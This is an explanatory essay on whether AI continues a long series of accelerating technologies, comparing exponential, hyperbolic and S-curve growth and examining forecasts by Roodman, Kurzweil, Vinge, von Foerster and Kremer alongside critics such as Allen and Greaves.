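# AI as the latest in a series of accelerating technologies, and what long-run trends imply for singularity forecasts

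## Growth curves and the meanings of "singularity"

People have claimed for more than a century that technology advances at an ever faster pace. Since the 1950s, writers have linked this claim to the word "singularity", meaning a future period in which change becomes too fast or too strange for present-day humans to follow. Many of them expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. In this view, AI belongs to a series of technologies that includes farming, steam power, electricity and computing, in which the gaps between arrivals shrank and each technology sped up what followed. If this is right, the history of the series should help forecasters predict something about the next few decades. What they can predict, and how much, depends on which quantity they track and which curve they fit to it.

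Two series from economic history lead to opposite forecasts. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and a forecaster who extends that trend expects the coming decades to resemble the recent ones. Gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. A forecaster who extends this record expects growth to keep speeding up. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, contrasts the two kinds of reasoning using terms from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An "inside view" starts from the specifics of the present case, and an "outside view" starts from how often such changes have happened before. Roodman uses the long record to challenge the inside view,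 without presuming that the record is the better guide.

The long record also supports a weaker conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", in which someone who trusts no particular model of why growth sped up should still give some probability to its speeding up again, because it has done so before. This argument doesn't give a date, since a forecaster needs a growth curve for that.

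### Four curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, so the yearly gains get larger but the doubling time stays fixed. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years, however large it has become. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The distinction between exponential and superexponential growth matters most here, and people often blur it by using "exponential" for anything that speeds up. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose percentage rate rises with a power of the quantity's own size, which makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date.

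An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a limit. The standard version comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who took the equation for exponential growth and multiplied the growth rate by (1 − N/K), where N is the present size and K is the limit. While N is a small fraction of K, this factor is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) changes the minus sign to a plus, which makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date instead of levelling off.

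All four curves in the table start at 100 and initially grow at 3% a year. The S-curve has a limit of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve has a feedback exponent, defined in the growth equation below, of 0.55.

| Years from start | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 160 | 178 | 182 | 207 |
| 40 | 220 | 297 | 332 | 711 |
| 60 | 280 | 451 | 605 | about 433,000 |

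After twenty years the S-curve is about 2% below the exponential, a gap smaller than the errors in most historical statistics. With a limit of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the gap would be about 0.2%. An observer on the early stretch therefore can't tell from the data whether a limit exists or where it is. That requires outside knowledge of what would stop the growth, such as how small a transistor can get. Sceptics are very likely right that every exponential in nature eventually bends, but this is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of when the bending starts. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that each way of building computers follows an S-curve, but argues that a new way takes over as the old one nears its limit, so that computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially or faster.

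### When a curve reaches infinity

A single equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

g = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the quantity, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is 1, doubling the size of an economy doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4.

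The date of the blow-up follows in a few steps. Over a short interval y rises by the fraction g, so y^B rises by the fraction B·g, and the growth rate rises with it. In symbols, dg/dt = B·g². It is easier to follow the reciprocal, 1/g, because this equation makes it fall by exactly B every year. It starts at 1/g0, where g0 is today's growth rate, and when it hits zero the growth rate is infinite. That happens after

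time left = 1/(B·g0).

Roodman writes the same quantity as y0^(−B)/(s·B), with y0 for today's size. The two expressions agree because g0 = s·y0^B.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from GWP figures back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 (with a standard error of 0.05). If growth starts at 3% a year, 1/g0 is 33.3. The reciprocal of the growth rate then falls by 0.55 a year and reaches zero in about 61 years. The first doubling takes about 19 years, by which time the growth rate has reached 4.4%. The next two take 13 and 9 years. Each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 61 years. At a steady 3%, the economy would grow about sixfold in that time.

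With B at zero, size has no effect on the growth rate, and the equation gives ordinary exponential growth, y = y0·e^(s·t), which is finite at every date. A very small positive B does produce a singularity, but with B at 0.05 and growth at 3% it is 667 years away. The result is just as sensitive to the current growth rate. If growth stays at 3% for the next twenty years, a forecaster whose B now puts the singularity 61 years away will get 61 years again when they repeat the calculation, although by then they would have good reason to doubt that B.

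This sensitivity explains why Roodman's fitted model gives an earlier date than recent growth does. The model puts the median year of explosion at 2047, 28 years after his data end in 2019. The simple formula implies that an economy 28 years from infinity with a B of 0.55 should be growing by roughly 6.5% a year. But world output took 19 years to double before 2019, which is under 4% a year, and starting from that rate the formula gives a date around 2070. The model is fitted to twelve thousand years of history, and recent growth has been slower than that long-run trend.

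Not every superexponential curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In a double exponential, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of the quantity's size. The quantity soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Roodman draws this contrast between hyperbolic growth and demographer Ronald Lee's model, whose solutions are double exponentials. Kurzweil's curve for computing power is also a double exponential. Evidence that growth has been speeding up is therefore not by itself evidence for a date at which it becomes infinite.

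### Three senses of "singularity"

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is the date at which a hyperbolic curve, if extended, becomes infinite. People who fit such curves do not expect output or population to become infinite. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster was at least half joking when he and his colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity in November 2026. The economist Robert Solow thought the implication absurd, and distinguished a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that does so "before Christmas".

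In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, Roodman (2020) suggests that the equation that predicts infinite output loses accuracy beyond some range, where a factor it neglects starts to matter. That factor could be delay, since the equation feeds every gain back into growth at once, while real inventions take time to spread. With delays included, output stays finite, though it may still become very large. The neglected factor could also be natural resources. When Roodman adds them to a simulated economy, the take-off depletes them and output crashes. He interprets the infinity as a sign of instability, which could produce a boom, a collapse or a mixture of the two.

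Kurzweil uses the word differently, to mean technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite, so the curve has no mathematical singularity. In his view, the change will seem like a rupture to people with today's brains because growth will look almost vertical to them. He expects that perspective to change as humans merge with their technology and become much more intelligent, and he describes life after the Singularity in some detail.

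In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) defines the singularity by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". He argues by analogy with humans and other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did the same at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans left the other animals, and they could create still more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. Besides AI, Vinge lists large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as possible routes to such minds.

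Different evidence bears on each sense. Growth statistics can count for or against a hyperbolic curve, but they are much weaker evidence about Vinge's event. A laboratory could build a mind greater than any human's while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year, and output could grow at 10% a year, far above anything in the modern global record, without any such mind. Vinge thought that technical progress without superhuman intelligence would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He used a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, to estimate when such minds would become feasible, but he derived what would follow their arrival from the analogy with evolution.

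### Early versions of the idea

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography headed 1904, the American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration using coal output. The world's output, counted as usable power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade back. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered "accuracy enough for his purposes". He wrote that at this rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

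A fixed ten-year doubling is exponential growth, so the coal figures alone do not show a rising growth rate. Adams got his acceleration by assuming doubling times of twenty-five or fifty years before 1800, and he admitted that for those centuries theory could "assume what it likes". He also tried a rule by which each century's force is the square of the previous century's, which in modern terms is a double exponential. He had no way to choose between these formulas and hardly claimed to. He was also unsure how the growth would end. He thought the human mind would soon settle into a new equilibrium if it behaved like an explosive, and would reach its limits of growth if it behaved like a plant, which is essentially an S-curve.

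The disagreement between smooth acceleration and sudden jumps was already present in Adams's own work, since elsewhere he leaned towards abrupt change. Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor* describes how Adams borrowed the "rule of phase" from physical chemistry, under which water is ice, liquid or vapour and never anything in between. He divided history into five phases, with a sudden change from each to the next.

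The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it includes no date, measured quantity or mention of machine intelligence, so it is weak evidence for any particular forecast. When Vinge quoted it in 1993, he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge connected the word to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

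### Four positions on AI

Kurzweil holds that AI is the next stage of an acceleration that has run through biological evolution and then every earlier technology. Others, who draw much of their evidence from Roodman's work, attribute the acceleration to a feedback loop in which people and output generate ideas and ideas generate more output, and they see AI as the most likely way for the loop to speed up again. Writers who expect sudden breaks, including the economist Hanson (2000), see either long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt jumps to a faster pace, or a runaway that begins once AI systems can improve themselves. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect its effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, at the pace at which firms, laws and habits change.

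## Kurzweil's case that AI is the next stage of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed early software for reading printed text and recognising speech. His 2001 essay is probably the best-known argument that AI continues an acceleration that began long ago. He argues that most forecasters go wrong because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so people who have lived through twenty years of progress expect the next hundred to go at the same pace. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and thinks it makes long-range forecasts far too cautious.

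### How the law works

Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns to evolution, in which he includes technology as well as living things. Each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster. DNA gave cells a digital record of which designs had worked. Engineers now use computers to design the next computers. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004), a short restatement, describes a chain in which evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use that technology to create its successors.

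As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the growth rate itself rise. Any single method still has a limit, but as it nears that limit, researchers come under pressure to find a replacement. He contrasts this with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run short. In his account, technological growth depends mainly on earlier tools and human ingenuity responding to changing markets, and it doesn't use these up. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but doesn't expect anyone to get near that limit this century.

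The essay includes a small model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = C1·W and dW/dt = C2·V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. The acceleration appears only when he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which he assumes grows exponentially at a rate of its own:

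dW/dt = C2·N·V

The growth rate of W is now C1·C2·N, which rises by a fixed percentage each year because N does. The result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has time squared in the exponent, so its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead. Solved correctly, his assumptions do give a double exponential, and the slip doesn't affect his conclusion.)

In this model, the extra acceleration comes from growing budgets, which Kurzweil assumes rather than explains. If spending levelled off, computing power would go back to growing at a steady rate.

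### Five ways of building computers

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers, plotted by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five computing paradigms, his term for basic ways of building a computer. In chronological order, they are the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, wartime codebreaking machines made from relays, the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor machines of the first space launches, and personal computers with integrated circuits.

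Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years. It applies only to integrated circuits, which Kurzweil counts as the fifth paradigm in a trend that was already more than half a century old. He prefers speed per dollar to transistor counts because it also captures improvements in design, such as parallel processing and better use of memory. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth paradigm.

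He plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate gives a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The curve he fitted to the data is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

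On this curve the doubling time is 3.6 years in 1910, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.8 years in 1966 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil's rounded figures fit the curve fairly well, although "every year" is slightly too fast for 2000. The growth rate itself rises by only about 1.2% a year. In his model the growth rate rises in step with spending, but spending on computers grew far faster than 1.2% a year during the twentieth century, so each extra dollar must have bought less progress than the model assumes.

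The chart is good evidence that cheaper computing did not depend on any one technology, since the improvement continued through four changes of method. It is weaker evidence for the upward bend, because Kurzweil chose famous machines and a sample of ordinary ones might bend differently. Four changes are also not many to infer a law from. Researchers under pressure have a reason to look for a sixth paradigm, but physics may not allow one as good as the fifth. Computing prices since 2001 provide a separate test.

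Kurzweil treats AI as part of a larger change than a sixth way of building computers. His longer series runs from cells to DNA to a species that makes technology, and its next step is a shift from biological thinking to a hybrid of biological and machine thought. He expects machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it, because they can copy what they learn. His team spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and anyone could then download the trained patterns in seconds.

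### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He bases this on his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which he supports with a list of milestones that get closer together over time.

If the rate of progress is 1 in 2000 and doubles every ten years, it is 2^(t/10) after t years. Adding this up over a century gives (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress. To reach 20,000, the doubling itself has to speed up, as Kurzweil says it does. The change needn't be large, since a constant doubling time of nine and a half years would give the same total.

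He has expressed the claim in several other ways. His article *Reinventing humanity* equates the whole twentieth century's progress with 20 years at the 2000 rate, and gives the time needed for each of the next two equal amounts of progress. In a talk published as Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he puts the figure at 25 years. The table compares these figures with those implied by a rate of progress that doubles every ten years.

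| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | Rate doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 20th century, at the 2000 rate | 20 or 25 years | 14 years |
| Time for the first 20 years of progress after 2000 | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Time for the next 20 years of progress | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Time for the first 100 years of progress after 2000 | 25 years | 30 years |
| Progress in the 21st century, at the 2000 rate | 20,000 years | 14,800 years |

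Most of the gaps are small, but the figures don't all come from one curve. A century of progress in 25 years requires a doubling time of about 7.4 years. If that pace continued to 2100, the total would be about 125,000 years of progress, six times his headline figure of 20,000. Because growth compounds, small changes in the doubling time change the total greatly, so the 20,000 is better read as an illustration than as an estimate. Its unit is also unclear, because nobody has a measure for technology as a whole comparable to calculations per dollar for computing.

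Even if the rate of progress doubled every ten years, progress in 2100 would be 1,024 times as fast as in 2000, though still finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered criticism of his use of exponential curves from the writer Kevin Kelly by comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past from outside.

### The dates, and what changed in 2024

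Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity so that he could turn the falling price of computing into dates for AI. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. He argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move these dates by only a few years. This holds on his curve, where computing per dollar rises tenfold about every three years in the early 2020s. If computing per dollar instead doubled every two years, a tenfold error would move the date by nearly seven years.

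His best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI, which he first gave in 1999, and 2045 for the singularity. He kept both in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. But in a Science Friday interview about the book, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described two of the underlying numbers differently.

The first is the shape of the computing curve. In 2001 he stressed that it bent upwards on a logarithmic graph, but he now calls it "an absolutely straight line". A straight line on such a graph means a constant growth rate, so the chart as he now describes it no longer shows growth speeding up. The line runs from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion for the latest machine. That is about 54 doublings in a little over eighty years, or one every year and a half. His 2001 formula gives about 1.1 trillion per dollar for 2020 and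 23 trillion for 2024.

The second is the amount of computing that matches a human. He told Science Friday that he had figured on about a trillion calculations per second, which is 1/20,000 of his 2001 estimate. At 135 billion per dollar, $1,000 buys 135 times the lower estimate but only about 1/150 of the older one. He was speaking informally, and the two estimates may count different operations. Still, if a trillion is enough, sufficient hardware was already cheap in 2024, so the wait until 2029 must be for software, and the price chart doesn't show how long that will take.

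Kurzweil now also describes the singularity more concretely. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes his forecast that around 2045 people will expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. The Cato Institute's review of the book reports that he expects this merger of biological and digital thinking to be under way by the end of the 2020s.

He has since kept to 2029 while others moved to earlier dates. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on the Moonshots podcast, where he noted that Elon Musk had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do anything a human can, for 2026. Kurzweil thought that year's systems would remind people of AGI but not convince them. According to Lifeboat Foundation's notice of another interview, *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Will Change Humanity Completely by 2030* (2026), by June 2026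 he was explaining why 2029 looked increasingly conservative.

### Altman's gentle version

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also described progress as a smooth curve. Altman (2025) writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this feels much less strange than it should. His explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, is that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as people climb a long arc of exponential progress.

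This fits the mathematics better than some of Kurzweil's own language. In *Reinventing humanity* he writes that growth turns explosive beyond "the knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no knee. It looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point, and the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. People on such a curve could therefore live through very large changes without noticing a break, as Altman suggests. But the absence of a noticeable break is no evidence of how far growth will go, since an S-curve also looks exponential at first.

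A smooth path is not necessarily a safe one, either. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objects that Altman tries to persuade readers in his essay that everything will be fine, whereas thezvi thinks that by default it will not be.

### The complexity brake

Cheap computing leads to AI only if someone can produce the software. Kurzweil accepted this in 2001 and proposed two main ways to produce it. One was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, and eventually have computers read all the world's books and journals. The other, which he found the most compelling, was to scan a brain in fine detail and copy its design. He expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells could scan the brain from inside.

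Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, that the software would not arrive in time. Allen and Greaves (2011) wrote that running existing programs faster would not produce a singularity, and that smarter programs would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They held that such understanding comes irregularly, through breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. It also gets harder to extend, because researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would take a very long time.

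This argument rules out 2045 only if no route to the software succeeds by then. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argue that a scan is not enough to duplicate a brain, because engineers must also know how the scanned parts behave. On building from scratch, they saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially. AI Impacts considers their case unproven because their article describes progress as slow without measuring either its speed or how much remains to be done.

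Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the reply. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like his "work until they don't", and he answered that this confuses a paradigm with the longer trend. Engineers stopped shrinking vacuum tubes, but computing kept improving. He also compared his law to thermodynamics, in which each gas particle moves unpredictably while the gas as a whole behaves predictably. The comparison explains how a smooth trend can emerge from many unpredictable projects, but it gives little reason to expect the trend to last, because research projects depend on budgets and on each other, while gas particles obey fixed physical laws.

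His argument from the genome is stronger. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but the genome that specifies its design holds only tens of millions of bytes of relevant information. Much of the brain must therefore consist of a few repeated patterns, filled in by learning, and Kurzweil pointed out that AI systems can learn too. This limits how long the design has to be, though it doesn't show that the design is easy to find. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the demand for understanding altogether, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

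The large-scale training of neural networks since 2011 counts against Allen and Greaves's main premise. Developers of language models write a fairly short learning procedure and run it on enormous quantities of text. The system repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Systems made this way can hold conversations, translate and write working software. Their developers did not need a scientific theory of cognition first, and they often can't explain how a trained network produces a particular answer. The complexity brake may well slow the science of the brain, but that has not prevented engineers from building capable software.

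Kurzweil was more accurate, though developers did not take the route he favoured. They trained networks on written material, his second choice, rather than copying a scanned brain. The networks' combination of a compact design and a great deal of learning also resembles his account of the genome.

Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware would not be enough by itself. Most language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, and a forecaster in 2001 could not have used computing prices to predict when it would arrive. The growth in training has depended on companies spending far more on each system as well as on cheaper chips, and Kurzweil assumes in his model that spending will grow.

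## The case that growth feeds on itself: people, ideas and output

Several economists have tried to explain acceleration by forces within the economy, without Kurzweil's assumption that budgets keep growing. In their account, more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and goods, and the extra output supports more people. Each cycle takes less time than the last, so growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential. The account also helps explain why the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, and why some people expect AI to restart it.

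### Doomsday in 2026

Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes roughly follow S-curves, because crowding makes them compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that creatures able to communicate might behave differently. They worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, and they borrowed their reasoning from game theory. Animals that can't communicate play against one another. Humans can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be a more effective one, so the gap between births and deaths could widen as numbers grow:

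growth rate of N = a·N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. This is the growth equation g = s·y^B with B = 1/k.

To estimate the constants, they collected 24 figures for world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7%. For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, when the United Nations figure was 3.0 billion. Because k is so close to one, B is about 1.01, and population doubles roughly whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. From 1960 the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. (The paper prints somewhat shorter doubling times, which don't follow from its own equation.)

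The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November, and the paper's title includes that date. Since the margin of error was five and a half years either way, the choice of day was plainly a joke, but the year was meant seriously. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They argued that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The forecast was conditional on growth continuing unchecked, and they wanted to keep it from coming true with a "peoplo-stat", some form of control that would hold the average family at just above two children.

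They also extended the curve backwards. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Kremer's derivation

The coalition argument leaves out how a larger population feeds itself. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) offers a mechanism based on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time, though only one can use a given plough. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a billion. A larger population therefore gets more out of each invention, and it also contains more people who might make one.

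The model starts with output:

Y = A·P^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is the number of people, and α is a number between zero and one. Land also affects output, but its quantity is fixed, so Kremer sets it to one and it drops out of the formula. With land fixed, each extra person adds less output than the last, so income per person, Y/P = A·P^(α−1), falls as population rises unless technology improves.

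The next assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When income is above some subsistence level m, population grows, and when income is below m, population shrinks. In the simple version of the model this adjustment is immediate, so income is always at m. Setting A·P^(α−1) equal to m and solving for P gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share of output, which makes α two-thirds. Population then rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe this as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory: before industrialization, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population.

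Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. With c for inventiveness per person,

growth rate of A = c·P

By the population formula, P grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. Hence

growth rate of P = c·P/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so the exponent B is exactly 1. The resulting curve is nearly the same as the one von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted.

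Where ideas spread between countries, even slowly, a country's growth depends on the combined population of all the places whose ideas reach it, so the argument does not imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer because it could use what people elsewhere had invented.

The assumption about percentages is easier to doubt. Inventions may get harder to make, or each may add less than the one before. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a more general rule, in which the yearly increase in A is c·P·A^φ. Kremer's simple model is the case where φ is 1. If φ is 0, each invention adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of what people already know. Kremer calculates that population growth would then be proportional to P^(2/3), so B falls from 1 to two-thirds and growth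 is still hyperbolic. With α at two-thirds, the general result is B = 1 − (1−φ)/3, which is positive as long as φ is above −2. So ideas can get much harder to find without ending the acceleration, as long as more output keeps producing more people.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer fitted his equation to population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. The best-fitting exponent was 1.03 (standard error 0.08), or 1.22 if he stopped at 1960. The ancient figures are rough, but the rise in growth rates is large. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, by about 0.04% a year from then to the year 1, and by about 0.07% a year from then to 1600.

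A series like this can't easily distinguish Kremer's explanation from one in which technology speeds up for reasons unrelated to population, so he looked for places that had developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people. According to the model, those regions should have advanced faster and become more densely populated by the time Columbus sailed.

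The ranking matched the prediction. In 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. By Kremer's account, Tasmanians lacked several mainland Australian tools, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer estimates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order one time in 24, and all five, including Flinders Island, one time in 120.

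He also used the model to predict population densities. He set the pace of invention to match the Old World's actual density, then applied the same pace elsewhere.

| Region | Land area, million km² | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by choice) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
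| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | not given |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are reasonable, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The pace of invention needed to match the Old World is also about six times the pace that Kremer's own world data imply. He acknowledges both problems and suggests that the early population figures may be too low, land quality may have differed between regions, or the simple research equation may be wrong.

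The odds of one in 24 and one in 120 are also weaker evidence than they look, because they assume that without Kremer's mechanism every ranking would be equally likely. A large landmass has other advantages besides more inventors, such as more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates, and five regions are too few to separate these effects. The Tasmanian case is also disputed. Vaesen (2016) used ethnographic and archaeological data to test two other models that tie the complexity of a society's tools to its population, including one built to explain Tasmania. The results cast doubt on both models and on explanations from population size in general. The regional test probably does show that small, isolated societies tend to fall behind, but it gives much weaker support for a growth rate exactly proportional to population.

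### From people to output

Population stopped being a good proxy for the size of the economy once incomes began to rise. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which living standards hardly changed, followed by a dramatic increase within two centuries. Roodman therefore models gross world product, which he considers a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate.

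Roodman illustrates the feedback with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. After a third generation, each input would be at 42 and output at 1,764. If technology stayed at one unit, output would rise to 2, 4 and then 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

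In this example, output is the square of the inputs, and each input grows by an amount equal to output. If investment happens continuously instead of once a generation, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, so B is 0.5. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from the historical record. He infers that returns to investment in technology have been roughly constant over the very long run, meaning that each unit of output invested in technology has improved it by about the same amount.

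This account conflicts with the growth model most economics students learn, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. In Solow's model, technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman points out that this result is steady because the assumed rates are. When he lets every input depend on output, his model economies almost always explode or decay rather than grow at a constant rate. When Solow wrote, however, industrial countries had grown fairly steadily for about a century, and a model that fits the recent past is a sensible place to start.

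### Adding chance to the curve

Real economies suffer plagues, wars and financial crises, and a smooth curve leaves these out. Roodman adds them with the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. Put informally, his equation is

growth rate of output = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where δ allows for steady losses, such as equipment wearing out or knowledge disappearing. The shocks arrive continuously, and because growth depends on the size of the economy, their effects last. A plague that shrinks output also slows the growth that follows, while an early invention brings later ones forward.

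He starts the model in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Of 20 simulated histories, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE. When he restarts the model from the actual output of 2019, about $74 trillion, half the simulated histories reach infinite output by 2047. The calculated chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69.

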